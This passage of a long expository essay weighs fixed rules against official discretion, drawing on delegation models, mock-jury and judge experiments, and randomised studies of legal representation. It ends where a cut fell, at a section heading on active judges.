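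Talk can be worthless when interests diverge further. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides, Wolitzky (2024) gives two such cases: a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a sender who wants a "yes" whatever the facts. Many permit applicants are in the second position. Some claims are still credible. A seller who wants to sell one of two goods, and doesn't care which, has no reason to lie about which is better. In one of Wolitzky's examples, saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

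The regulator could instead let the company choose. Bengt Holmström's work of 1977 and 1984 began the study of delegation, in which the less informed side commits in advance to a set of permitted decisions and the expert picks one. The table applies these models to the fleet example and gives the typical error in number of cars, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference between the actual fleet size and the right one.

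| Arrangement | Company wants 10 cars too many | 30 too many | 60 too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator ignores the company and approves 50 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Regulator listens, then decides | 18 | 29 | 29 |
| Company chooses freely | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Company chooses up to the best cap | 9 (cap of 90) | 23 (cap of 70) | 29 (cap of 50) |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that even letting the company choose freely serves the decision-maker better than listening to it, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. This is because a company that chooses freely uses everything it knows. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme, though Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes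 this using a different model.

A cap does at least as well as the other arrangements in every column. The company can choose any fleet up to the cap without persuading anyone, and no argument will get it a larger one. As the conflict grows, the best cap falls until the company has no choice left. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) showed that a cap is the best arrangement for almost all common distributions when the conflict is small. But if large fleets are rarely the right answer and the company's bias is big enough, the regulator does better to ignore the company.

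But the regulator has to keep its word. If the company picks 60 cars, the regulator can work out that the right number is 50 and will be tempted to cut the fleet. A company that expects this will exaggerate, and its requests become cheap talk again. Alonso and Matouschek show that a regulator with a long series of cases can resist the temptation in order to keep later requests honest. When the company wants 10 cars too many, the regulator will keep its promise if it cares about each case at least 31 percent as much as the one before, and that figure rises to 75 percent when the company wants 30 too many.

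Eloquence has no role in these models, since the regulator sees through every claim and talk fails only because interests differ. Real people are more trusting. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) had 466 participants play managers and workers. Only the worker knew which of three projects was best, and the two sides' interests sometimes clashed. Managers who had to delegate let the worker choose from an average of 2.6 projects when the chance of a clash was 25 percent, 1.9 when it was 40 percent and 1.7 when it was 60 percent. Managers who could either delegate or listen chose to listen in 63 to 71 percent of cases, although workers explicitly lied in the great majority of clashes. When the chance of a clash was 60 percent, managers earned less by listening or delegating than they would have by always choosing the same project. Eloquence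 played no part in this result, because the workers picked their messages from a short list.

### Why a well-informed official may want tied hands

Deciding in advance can help even an official whom nobody can fool. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagine policymakers who have the right goals and understand the effects of everything they do. They can still get a worse result by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule, because other people act on what they expect the policymakers to do.

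Their simplest example is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that living there is worth £3 million to the residents, floods would do £20 million of damage, and levees cost £8 million. Once the houses exist, the government should build the levees, because they cost less than the damage they would prevent. People foresee this and build houses, and society is £5 million worse off than if the land had stayed empty. If people were sure the government would never build levees, they would not build houses there.

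The residents' argument for levees wins on its merits, but they could create the facts that support it by building on the flood plain. Similarly, a company that has already put 10,000 driverless cars on the road can truthfully tell a regulator that suspending them would strand passengers. If it expects that argument to work, it has a reason to deploy early. A law against building on the flood plain is more reliable than a promise never to build levees, because it applies before there are any families to protect.

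The paper's main example is inflation. In the model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected. A central bank that makes a new decision each year is always tempted to add a little inflation. People learn to expect it, so the country gets higher inflation and no extra jobs. An official with discretion cannot make people believe in advance that she will do what the best rule prescribes. Fischer (1988) recounts that until 1977, discretion had seemed at least as good as any rule because she could always choose to follow the best one.

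A large firm can exploit an official's flexibility in a similar way. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator that waits to see what banks do before deciding how much capital a vague standard requires. Suppose that extra capital at a bank is worth 10 to the public and would cost the bank 6 to raise now, but 11 later. Under a rule announced in advance, the bank pays 6. Under the standard, it starts with too little capital, and the regulator then does not require more because the cost of 11 exceeds the benefit of 10. A small bank among many could not do this, because its behaviour would hardly affect the requirement. Kotowski and colleagues call rules immune to this posturing, though their model assumes enforcement and omits lobbying over the rule's content.

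### Paying for the decision once or every time

Kaplow argues that rules make more sense when many cases will arise, because lawmakers do the extra work of writing a rule only once, while people have to interpret a standard in every case. Suppose a rule costs £500,000 to write and £1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs £50,000 to write and £10,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper overall if there are more than 50 cases.

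The case for rules is stronger when one side argues far better, because a standard gives the better advocate a new chance to win in every dispute. However, a rule that will govern 50 cases is worth far more effort at the drafting stage than any single case is. A company with the best advocates will send them to argue over the draft, and if they win, the result will carry into all 50 cases. The people on the other side may not yet know that the rule will affect them.

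Simple rules also prohibit too much and too little. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour stops a careful driver from going faster on an empty motorway and lets someone drive at 60 in fog. A more detailed rule could set a different limit for each combination of traffic and weather. But as in a tax code, every extra category gives advocates another boundary to argue over. Making a rule fit better can therefore make it more sensitive to argument.

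### Finding the break-even point

Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications, 80 for safe systems and 20 for unsafe ones. If it uses a fixed threshold on a test score, it refuses 15 percent of the safe systems and approves 20 percent of the unsafe ones. A reviewer with discretion refuses only 5 percent of the safe systems, but companies persuade her to approve each unsafe one with probability w. Refusing a safe system does 1 unit of harm, and approving an unsafe one does 5.

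- Threshold: (80 × 0.15 × 1) + (20 × 0.20 × 5) = 32
- Reviewer: (80 × 0.05 × 1) + (20 × w × 5) = 4 + 100w

The two lead to equal losses when w, the chance that an advocate makes a convincing case for the wrong side, is 28 percent. If the companies hire ordinary advocates, for whom w is 10 percent, the reviewer's mistakes lead to a loss of only 14. With superb advocates, for whom w is 90 percent, the loss is 94. Bayesian discounting would help her only a little, because even if she knew that w was 90 percent, her best policy would be to refuse every application, for a loss of 80.

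If approving an unsafe system is k times as bad as refusing a safe one, the break-even value of w is 0.20 + 0.4/k. That is 60 percent when the two mistakes are equally bad and 22 percent when k is 20. For a catastrophic risk, the choice between the reviewer and the threshold depends almost entirely on which approves fewer unsafe systems.

The regulator can also combine the threshold with a reviewer's judgment. It can let the reviewer waive the threshold for systems that fail it, or give her a one-way override, which lets her refuse systems that pass but not approve those that fail. The table shows the loss under each arrangement when the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the threshold's.

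| Chance that a company persuades the reviewer to approve an unsafe system | Threshold alone | Reviewer alone | Threshold with waivers | Threshold with one-way override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 14 | 29 | 17 |
| 28% | 32 | 32 | 43 | 21 |
| 50% | 32 | 54 | 61 | 25 |
| 90% | 32 | 94 | 93 | 33 |

Waivers improve on the threshold alone only while w is below about 14 percent, whereas the one-way override does so until w reaches about 83 percent. Even if companies always persuaded the reviewer, the override's loss would be only 35, because the worst she could do is refuse a few more safe systems. A company that persuades her gets only the approval that the threshold would have given anyway.

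### When the rule itself goes wrong

These figures assume that the threshold keeps working as well as it did at first. Companies may learn to pass the test without becoming safer, for instance by driving the required miles on empty roads. If the share of unsafe systems that pass rises from 20 to 60 percent, the expected loss from using the threshold rises from 32 to 72, and the reviewer becomes the better choice unless w is above 68 percent. Changes in technology can also make the threshold less accurate, even if no one cheats. A limit chosen for one generation of machines, such as an amount of computing power used to train an AI model, may pick out the wrong ones in the next.

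New situations are harder still, because a numerical limit in a regulation applies even when an official could see that the case is unlike anything the drafters had in mind. Kotowski and colleagues likewise find that standards become more attractive as the regulator's uncertainty about the right policy grows, because under a standard the regulator can learn from what firms do before it decides. Rules can partly address this by prescribing different actions for different circumstances, but only for circumstances that somebody foresaw. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes this kind of rule from one such as "no flood relief, period."

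An expiry date forces lawmakers to look at an old threshold again, but its effect depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the limit disappears, a company that dislikes it only has to prolong the argument, whereas if a stricter limit replaces it, the company has to win the argument to get relief. Expiry also weakens commitment, since people may buy land on a flood plain if they expect the ban on building to lapse in three years.

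Slow amendment keeps the rule open to argument but separates that argument from the case at hand. A legislature might require two votes a year apart and apply any change only to later applications. The company then can't rescue its current application by attacking the rule, and critics have a year to find the flaw in an argument that seemed unanswerable at first. Alexander, for example, changed his mind about Velikovsky when he read the rebuttals. But a bad rule stays in force for at least a year after everyone has recognised it as bad.

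One-way overrides can respond faster because they let an official act at once on a danger that the drafters missed. But they don't help when an outdated rule blocks a safe system, and they leave the official open to advocates who want a refusal. If a rival firm persuaded her to refuse 60 percent of the safe systems in the example, the number of safe systems refused would rise from about 15 to 53 out of 80. A one-way override also requires that it be clear which decision is the cautious one. Keeping a driverless car off the road is usually safer than letting it drive, but either withholding or approving a new drug may kill patients. In such a case, an advocate will try to persuade the official that approval is the cautious choice.

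## Laboratory experiments on jurors, judges and trial procedure

The break-even figures above depend on how often a skilled advocate can win with the wrong case. Laboratory experiments help estimate this for human advocates.

### The same evidence in a different order

In 1988, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie gave 130 students the evidence from a murder trial. They presented each side's evidence either in story order (the order in which events happened) or in witness order (the order in which witnesses testified). The table shows the share of students who voted to convict.

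| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All the students had the same facts, but conviction rates ranged from 31 to 78 percent across the groups. When only the prosecution had a well-ordered story, the conviction rate was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than in the two groups where the sides were matched, and when only the defence had one, it was 28 to 32 points lower.

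Pennington and Hastie's explanation is that jurors assemble the evidence into a story and choose the verdict that fits it best, so an advocate who supplies a ready-made story has an advantage. Forgetting doesn't seem to cause the effect, because in later experiments people remembered the evidence equally well whether or not it was easy to turn into a story. People who judged the whole case at the end behaved as the story theory predicts, but those who judged after each block of evidence seemed to keep something more like a running total.

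Keeping a running total can also bias jurors. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes work by Carlson and Russo, who gave 126 students a mock civil case and 122 a mock criminal one. As they read, the participants noted which side they favoured. All of them first watched a 20-minute video, made for real jurors, that warned against hasty conclusions, but their early leanings still biased how they read new evidence. This may help whichever side makes the first good impression.

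### Testimony that jurors cannot check

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested how jurors respond to science they can't follow. They showed 54 adults an hour-long video of a trial in which a worker claimed that PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. In different versions, his expert witness used either plain words, such as "liver disease", or technical ones, such as "hepatomegaly", and had either prestigious or more modest credentials. Four graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information.

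When the testimony was technical, 91 percent of jurors sided with the worker if his expert was prestigious and 64 percent if he was not. When it was plain, the figures were 64 and 83 percent, but chance could easily explain that reversal. More jurors therefore sided with the prestigious expert when his testimony was harder to understand. Cooper and colleagues suggest that jurors who can't assess an argument rely on signs of who is likely to be right.

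The difference in verdicts, 91 versus 64 percent, is weaker evidence than the published p-value of 0.001 implies. The groups had only 12 and 16 members, and the same test on groups of that size gives a p-value of about 0.18. The jurors' estimates of the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer are better evidence. When the testimony was technical, these averaged 96 percent among jurors who heard the prestigious expert and 49 percent among those who heard the other. However, nobody cross-examined the experts, and the jurors did not deliberate. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded Cooper's wider project, reports that jurors also considered whether an expert was paid, and that both pay and credentials mattered more when testimony was complex.

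Jurors can miss bad science even when it is explained in plain language. McAuliff and Duckworth, in *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), had 223 adults eligible for jury service read a simulated child sexual abuse case in which the defence expert described his own study of witness memory. The study was either sound or had one of three flaws: no control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced the participants. Only the missing control group lowered the jurors' ratings of the study's quality. McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and a colleague had found the same pattern a year earlier with a workplace harassment case.

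Courts rely on opponents to expose such flaws. The title of Austin and Kovera (2015), *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence*, indicates that this can work, although a missing control group is also the flaw that jurors are most likely to notice unaided. An opposing expert may be less useful. In a 2008 experiment, Levett and Kovera found that hearing one made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general but no better at telling a sound study from a flawed one. Kovera concludes in an overview, published in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, that cross-examination and opposing experts help only sometimes.

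Deliberation may repair some of the damage, since one juror who understands a point can explain it to the rest. In the mock trial described in *Science in the Jury Box*, jurors understood mitochondrial DNA evidence better after deliberating. Changes to trial procedure can also make jurors more capable without changing the advocates. The legal scholar Valerie Hans recommends letting jurors take notes, ask questions and discuss the case during the trial, and giving them tutorials on the science.

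### Whether training protects judges

Judges have more practice than jurors at resisting advocates, but a number can influence them even when the argument around it fails. In 2001, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked 167 American federal magistrate judges how much they would award a badly injured man. Some of the judges first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than the court's $75,000 minimum. The motion had no merit because the injuries were so severe. Even so, the judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, 29 percent less than the $1,249,000 average among the other judges. Psychologists call this pull towards an earlier number anchoring. The judges seemed less susceptible than laypeople to two of the five biases tested, perhaps because of their training.

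Judges also have to disregard evidence that the law excludes. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information* (2005) that judges often struggled to do this, for example with a demand that one side had made in settlement talks or a conversation protected by lawyer-client privilege. The judges did better with a statement that the police had obtained unlawfully. According to the blog post *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), 20.7 percent of the judges who knew of the statement convicted the defendant, compared with 17.7 percent of those who did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

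Steblay and colleagues (2006) pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence also had a small but consistent effect on jurors' verdicts, even after a judge told them to ignore it. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, which quotes the analysis, adds that when the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason for it or said that the evidence had been illegally obtained.

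These results mean that advocates can benefit from an argument about admissibility even if they lose it, because they may have put the information in front of the person who will decide the case. A judge can protect jurors from this problem by ruling on the evidence before they hear it. A judge sitting alone has no such protection unless a colleague screens the evidence, and neither does a regulator who reads the whole application before deciding which parts to disregard.

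### One investigator or two opponents

In an adversarial trial, the parties gather and present the evidence to a largely passive judge, whereas in an inquisitorial trial the judge leads the inquiry. Fuller argued that adversarial presentation keeps a judge from settling too early on a familiar pattern. In 1972, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and a colleague tested this by having either two opposed people or a single person present the same facts. Some decision-makers had been given reason to expect a particular verdict, and this expectation influenced them less when two people presented. The comparison is limited because the single presenter addressed a passive listener, while an inquisitorial judge can ask her own questions.

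Opposed advocates can also introduce bias. In a 1973 experiment, Lind, Thibaut and Walker let participants playing lawyers decide how much evidence to gather. Those who represented one client searched longer when the early evidence went against that client. The decision-maker then saw a more evenly balanced case than the facts warranted. The weaker side's extra searching helps when the early evidence is misleading, but it makes a clear case look close when that evidence is accurate.

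The best procedure for uncovering a hidden fact seems to depend on what the parties know about each other. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) ran mock disputes between "Mr. Right", who should have won, and "Mr. Wrong", who knew something that discredited his own case. The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions when Mr. Right had no hint of the hidden fact. The adversarial procedure did better on both measures when he had some hint of it, probably because a party with a hint knows what to ask about and has more to gain from asking than the judge does. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's point that competition protects a naive judge only if the party who wants the truth to come out can produce it.

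Sometimes neither procedure brought out the decisive fact. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that inquisitorial decision-makers were still more accurate in those cases. Adversarial ones tended to split the disputed sum evenly, which gives Mr. Wrong half of what he should not get at all. An active judge may therefore help an outmatched party most when that party doesn't know what to ask.

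Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental participants invariably prefer adversarial procedures, in which each side has its own advocate, whatever legal system their own country uses. This preference may affect whether losers accept a decision, but it is weak evidence of whether the decision was right.

### Penalties, verification and reasons

Nobody knows the correct verdict in most real trials, so it is hard to tell which procedures improve accuracy. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) avoided this problem in *Nothing But the Truth* by using maths questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, with 324 students. Each question had two possible answers, and listeners had 60 seconds to choose one. They won 50 cents if they were right and lost 50 cents if they were wrong.

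In an experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins, two students who had seen the correct answer to a question each recommended an answer to other students, the listeners, who then chose their own. One of these "experts" earned money for every listener who got the question right, and the other for every listener who got it wrong. The listeners knew about these incentives but not which expert had which. Boudreau and McCubbins then added penalties for lying, or checks in which the experimenter silently replaced false statements with true ones. In another version, the experts had up to three turns each to give reasons, and the listeners read the transcript.

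| Arrangement | Change in experts' chance of telling the truth, compared with opposition alone | Change in listeners' chance of a correct answer, compared with having no experts |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed experts | – | +14 points (may be chance) |
| $1 penalty for each lie | +41 points | +51 points |
| $15 penalty for each lie | +44 points | +56 points |
| Checks half the time, no penalty | +5 points (may be chance) | +23 points |
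| Checks half the time, $1 penalty if caught | +41 points | +46 points |
| Experts exchange reasons freely | −11 points (may be chance) | +44 points |

The researchers could reliably detect little effect from opposition alone, although the paper's abstract is more positive about it. The gain came mainly when both experts gave the same answer. Listeners then tended to assume that it was true, and it nearly always was. A $1 penalty for lying worked almost as well as a $15 one, even though a lie that fooled all 11 listeners earned $5.50, possibly because lies about easy questions fool too few people to be worth a $1 penalty.

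Exchanging reasons worked differently. The expert who gained from wrong answers lied every time, so listeners always heard two conflicting recommendations, yet they still did much better than people working alone. This is probably because a listener can at least partly check a reason about a maths problem within a minute. Reasons about whether a risk is acceptable are much harder to check. The experts were students drawn at random, and many of their reasons came from a menu supplied by the researchers, so the experiment contained no real advocacy gap. It shows that exchanging reasons can help when the two sides are roughly matched, a condition that the original proposal for AI debate also required.

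In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) used the same experiments to test whether these arrangements can make up for a listener's lack of skill. They divided the listeners at the median SAT maths score. Working alone, the weaker half earned an estimated 9 cents a question and the stronger half 16 cents. With two opposed experts and no other safeguard, the figures were 7 and 19 cents, so the weaker listeners gained nothing. With a $15 penalty that made lying unprofitable for the experts, the figures were 35 and 36 cents, so listeners hardly needed to understand the question to do well.

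The paper concludes that exchanging reasons also closed the gap, but its figures support this less clearly. When the experts exchanged reasons freely, the weaker listeners earned 27 cents and the stronger ones 34. Both groups did much better than when they worked alone, but the estimated gap between them was still 7 cents. It was no longer statistically significant because the estimate was less precise. The stronger listeners still seem to have had an advantage in judging arguments.

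Penalties are harder to apply outside the laboratory. The experimenters knew the right answer and could fine every lie, whereas a court must first establish that a statement was false. An advocate who selects only helpful, true facts would never be fined. A court also cannot assume that the threat of punishment will make listeners trust the right people. In a large number of experiments, including several national surveys, *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan 2010) found that describing a claim as testimony to Congress or a court rarely changed how people responded to it. Boudreau and McCubbins's listeners, by contrast, took a quiz on exactly what each expert stood to gain or lose.

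### Why evidence still decides most real trials

Studies of real juries are more reassuring. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in 3,576 criminal jury trials how they would have decided the case. Judge and jury agreed in about three quarters of the trials, and the jury was more lenient in most of the others. In 2005, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues reported a similar rate of agreement in about 300 trials. Shari Diamond and colleagues recorded the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona and found that jurors worked through the evidence in detail and examined the content of experts' testimony as well as their credentials.

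Kalven and Zeisel thought that jurors mostly follow the evidence when it is clear, and that doubt about the evidence "liberates" them to follow their sympathies. Reskin and Visher (1986) found support for this when they interviewed 331 jurors from 38 sexual assault trials. Factors such as the victim's character influenced jurors mainly when the evidence was weak.

This can reconcile the two sets of findings, because researchers usually design mock trials to be close. If nearly everyone would convict whatever the lawyers did, an experiment could not detect the effect of a better story. In Pennington and Hastie's case, for instance, about 60 percent of participants voted to convict when the two sides were matched.

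If an excellent advocate tripled a client's odds of winning, a client with a 50 percent chance would win 75 percent of the time, one with a 3 percent chance would win 8.5 percent of the time, and one with a 97 percent chance would win 99 percent of the time. Suppose that 20 of 100 clients have a 50 percent chance, 40 have a 3 percent chance and 40 have a 97 percent chance. The advocate would raise the number of wins from 50 to 58, and five of the eight extra wins would come from the 20 close cases. The evidence would still decide most of the trials, but a client with a close case would have good reason to pay for the advocate.

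Close cases may also be more common in court than in disputes generally. *Jury Decision Making* reports that only a small and shrinking proportion of legal disputes end in a jury trial. If parties settle clear cases more readily, advocacy will matter in a larger share of the cases that remain.

However, the studies of real juries cannot show that advocacy is unimportant. The judges in Kalven and Zeisel's survey heard the same lawyers as the juries, so a brilliant speech could have persuaded both, and the survey would have counted that as agreement. The strength of the evidence also depends partly on the lawyers, who decide which witnesses to call and which tests to pay for. And the judges rated the opposing lawyers as evenly matched in about three quarters of the trials, so the survey included few large gaps in skill. In the example, an advocate who multiplied the odds of winning by 100 instead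 of 3 would raise a 3 percent chance to 76 percent.

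## Courts and arbitration when one side has the better lawyer

Pay disputes in New Jersey give the clearest evidence of how much a lawyer raises a client's odds. From 1978 to 1995, police officers and firefighters who could not agree on pay with their town went to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles the dispute. Sometimes both sides brought lawyers, sometimes only one did, and sometimes neither did. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013) collected 814 of these cases in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. The table shows how often the employer won.

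| | Union had no lawyer | Union had a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer had no lawyer | 41% | 19% |
| Employer had a lawyer | 71% | 45% |

Employers won 52 percentage points more often when only they had a lawyer than when only the union did. Having the only lawyer was associated with odds of winning about 3 times as high for unions and 3.5 times as high for employers. Employers won about as often when both sides had lawyers as when neither did, and chance could easily explain the four-point difference.

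Earlier researchers' figures on three other kinds of dispute follow a similar pattern.

| Dispute and outcome | No lawyers | One side only | Other side only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money claims in Pittsburgh: share of the claim awarded | 60% | 82% (plaintiff) | 24% (defendant) | 65% |
| Dismissed workers: cases the union won | 57% | 75% (union) | 46% (employer) | 65% |
| Child custody in California: mothers who got custody | 75% | 86% (mother) | 49% (father) | 65% |

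Nobody assigned these lawyers at random, so people with stronger cases may have been more likely to have one. In Pittsburgh, some defendants without lawyers may have known they owed the money. In California, nearly all the mothers wanted custody but some fathers may not have, and the fathers who hired lawyers were probably the ones who wanted it.

The New Jersey figures are harder to explain by the strength of each side's case, because pay disputes depend less on past conduct and a lawyer can improve a weak position by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. For the 620 cases with full records, Ashenfelter and colleagues adjusted for the year and the two sides' offers, and a lawyer still raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. Employers also won more often in the years when they used more lawyers relative to the unions. But the adjustments cannot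 rule out that lawyers went to the side with the better case.

### How choosing between two offers limits the loss

New Jersey used final-offer arbitration, in which each side proposes a pay rise and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. Ashenfelter and colleagues assume that the arbitrator decides what rise would be fair and picks the offer closer to it. If the union asks for 8 percent and the employer offers 6, the union wins whenever the arbitrator thinks a fair rise is above 7.

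Suppose the arbitrator's view is equally likely to be above or below 7. The paper estimates that a union's lawyer moves this view up by about 2.1 points on average, and that the views have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. The lawyer therefore raises the union's chance of winning from 50 to about 73 percent. Since the two offers are only 2 points apart, the expected pay rise goes up by 0.23 × 2, or a little under half a point. If the arbitrator could name any figure, it would go up by the full 2.1 points.

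The union in this example cannot win more than the 8 percent it asked for, however good its lawyer is. But with a good enough lawyer it could ask for 12 percent instead. The arbitrator would then pick the employer's 6 percent unless a fair rise seemed to be above 9, the midpoint between the two offers. The rule therefore limits what a lawyer can win with a given offer, but a much better lawyer makes a more extreme offer less risky.

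### When chance decides who gets more help

Several studies address the problem of selection by using a lottery or a rota to decide who gets more legal help. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied appeals over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, compared two later trials they ran with people facing eviction in the same state, one in a specialist Housing Court and one in an ordinary District Court. Seron and colleagues (2001) ran a trial on eviction cases in Manhattan, and Stapleton and Teitelbaum (1972) studied two juvenile courts that they called Zenith and Gotham. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied murder cases in Philadelphia, where a rota assigns every fifth defendant who cannot afford a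 lawyer to the public defender's office.

| Proceeding | More help | Less help | Good outcome for the client | With more help | With less help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment appeals | Offer of a student representative | List of other providers | Won | 76% | 72% |
| Massachusetts Housing Court | Offer of a lawyer for the whole case | Offer of a lawyer for the day | Kept the home | 33% | 34% |
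| Massachusetts District Court | Offer of a lawyer for the whole case | Training session only | Kept the home | 66% | 38% |
| Manhattan Housing Court | Lawyer | No lawyer | No final judgment against the tenant | 78% | 49% |
| Zenith juvenile court | Offer of a lawyer | No offer | Not found delinquent | 60% | 44% |
| Gotham juvenile court | Offer of a lawyer | No offer | Not found delinquent | No clear difference | No clear difference |
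| Philadelphia murder cases | Public defender | Private lawyer appointed by a judge | No life sentence | 81% | 74% |

More help made little measurable difference in three of these proceedings and a large difference in others. The results varied partly because the comparison groups were so different.

In the unemployment trial, 90 percent of the claimants who were offered a representative had one, while 39 percent of those who got no offer found one elsewhere, according to *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. The offer therefore changed whether a claimant had help in only about half of the cases. If a representative raised a claimant's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, the two groups would have differed by only about 8 points. With 207 claimants, the trial could not rule out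 a difference of 9. Greiner and Pattanayak therefore say they could reach no firm conclusion about the effect of actually having a representative.

The clearest effect of the offer was a delay. Cases took 53 days on average with an offer and 37 without, probably because the students needed time to investigate. The delay harmed claimants who would have won anyway, since they waited longer for money they needed while out of work.

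The Massachusetts Housing Court trial compared two amounts of legal help. All 184 participants first attended a training session or met a lawyer. About half were then offered a lawyer for the whole case. The rest could use a "lawyer for the day", who would represent them in hallway negotiations and mediation but would not file motions or speak to the judge. Lawyers spent about 12.4 hours on each case in the first group and at most 1.7 in the second. The two groups did about equally well, as would be expected if a short session achieves most of what a lawyer can.

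But both groups did about as badly as the people in the District Court who had no lawyer. Those people kept their homes 38 percent of the time, compared with 33 and 34 percent in the Housing Court. The three groups also saved similar amounts, averaging 1.6 to 1.9 months of the rent that the landlord claimed. People with a full lawyer in the District Court saved an average of 9.4 months, though the amounts varied widely. This comparison across courts suggests that neither kind of lawyer achieved much in the Housing Court, but it is risky, as Greiner and colleagues say, because the two trials also recruited different people.

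### Who asks for a lawyer

A lawyer can only change the result of a case that could go either way. The legal aid group in the District Court trial wrote to people whose landlords had sued them and enrolled in the trial only those whose cases it thought a lawyer could turn from a loss into a win. The group in the Housing Court trial waited for people to call and did little screening.

Greiner and colleagues doubt that screening explains the whole contrast, because the Housing Court caseload should also have included some cases where a lawyer could change the outcome, yet the two groups' results there were almost identical. But the Housing Court study was small. If a lawyer could have changed the outcome in only a third as many cases as in the District Court, the 28-point advantage would have shrunk to about 9 points, which is at the edge of the range consistent with the Housing Court results.

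The unemployment claimants in the trial may have been unusually able to manage on their own. Across Massachusetts, claimants won 47 percent of the appeals they brought and 75 percent of those that employers brought. Given the trial's mix of these two kinds of appeal, average claimants would have won about 57 percent of the time, but those in the trial who got no offer won 72 percent. Some of them had found other help, and people who track down a legal aid office may also be good at finding documents and preparing a case. We can therefore learn little from the trial about confused or frightened claimants who never call one.

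Selection can hide a lawyer's effect as well as exaggerate it. In Philadelphia, many defendants changed lawyers after the initial assignment. Public defenders ended up representing 59 percent of the defendants the rota assigned to them and 16 percent of the others. When Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, adjusting for their records and charges, public defenders seemed to reduce the chance of a life sentence by 5 percentage points. When they used the rota instead, the reduction was 16 points.

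The second method estimates the effect on defendants whose type of lawyer the rota changed. Assignment to a public defender lowered the share of life sentences from 26.2 to 19.5 percent, but the rota changed the type of lawyer in only about 44 percent of cases. Dividing the 6.7-point difference by 0.44 gives a reduction of about 15 points for those defendants, or 16 after adjusting for their backgrounds. The 16-point reduction is 62 percent of the rate among defendants assigned private lawyers. By the same method, public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19 percent and expected time in prison by 24 percent.

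### What the better lawyers did

Everyone in the Philadelphia comparison had a lawyer, so the difference came from how well the lawyers did their work. Public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs with investigators, and could hire experts from their own budget. Private lawyers received low flat fees and had to ask a judge for money to pay an expert. Some lawyers Anderson and Heaton interviewed also thought that judges preferred to appoint lawyers who would finish cases quickly. Anderson and Heaton conclude that the private lawyers prepared less. Anderson had worked for the public defender's organisation, which may have biased the interviews, but the difference in sentences was found by comparing cases assigned by rota.

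Better speeches to juries may have played only a small part in this. About 80 percent of defendants were convicted of something whichever lawyer they had. But public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, compared with a base rate of 28 percent. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the defenders persuaded more clients to accept a lesser charge, which spared them a murder conviction and a life sentence. If so, much of the advantage came from knowing which cases to fight and from persuading clients and prosecutors to agree to a plea.

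The effective lawyers in the eviction trials, those in the District Court, put pressure on landlords. They filed an average of 1.4 motions before judgment, compared with 0.18 in the Housing Court, and demanded a jury in 81 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent. A jury trial is harder to schedule, so demanding one gives the tenant more time and the landlord a reason to settle. However, 74 percent of the District Court tenants without lawyers also demanded a jury, so the demand alone cannot have saved many homes. Landlords may take it more seriously when the tenant has a lawyer who can try the case.

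In New Jersey, lawyers at first improved their clients' judgement too. From 1978 to 1983, employers with lawyers offered pay rises about 0.6 percentage points higher than other employers, which brought the two sides closer. The effect disappeared after 1983. Ashenfelter and colleagues infer that lawyers had stopped moderating their clients' expectations and mainly worked to persuade the arbitrator.

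### Whether an active judge can replace a lawyer

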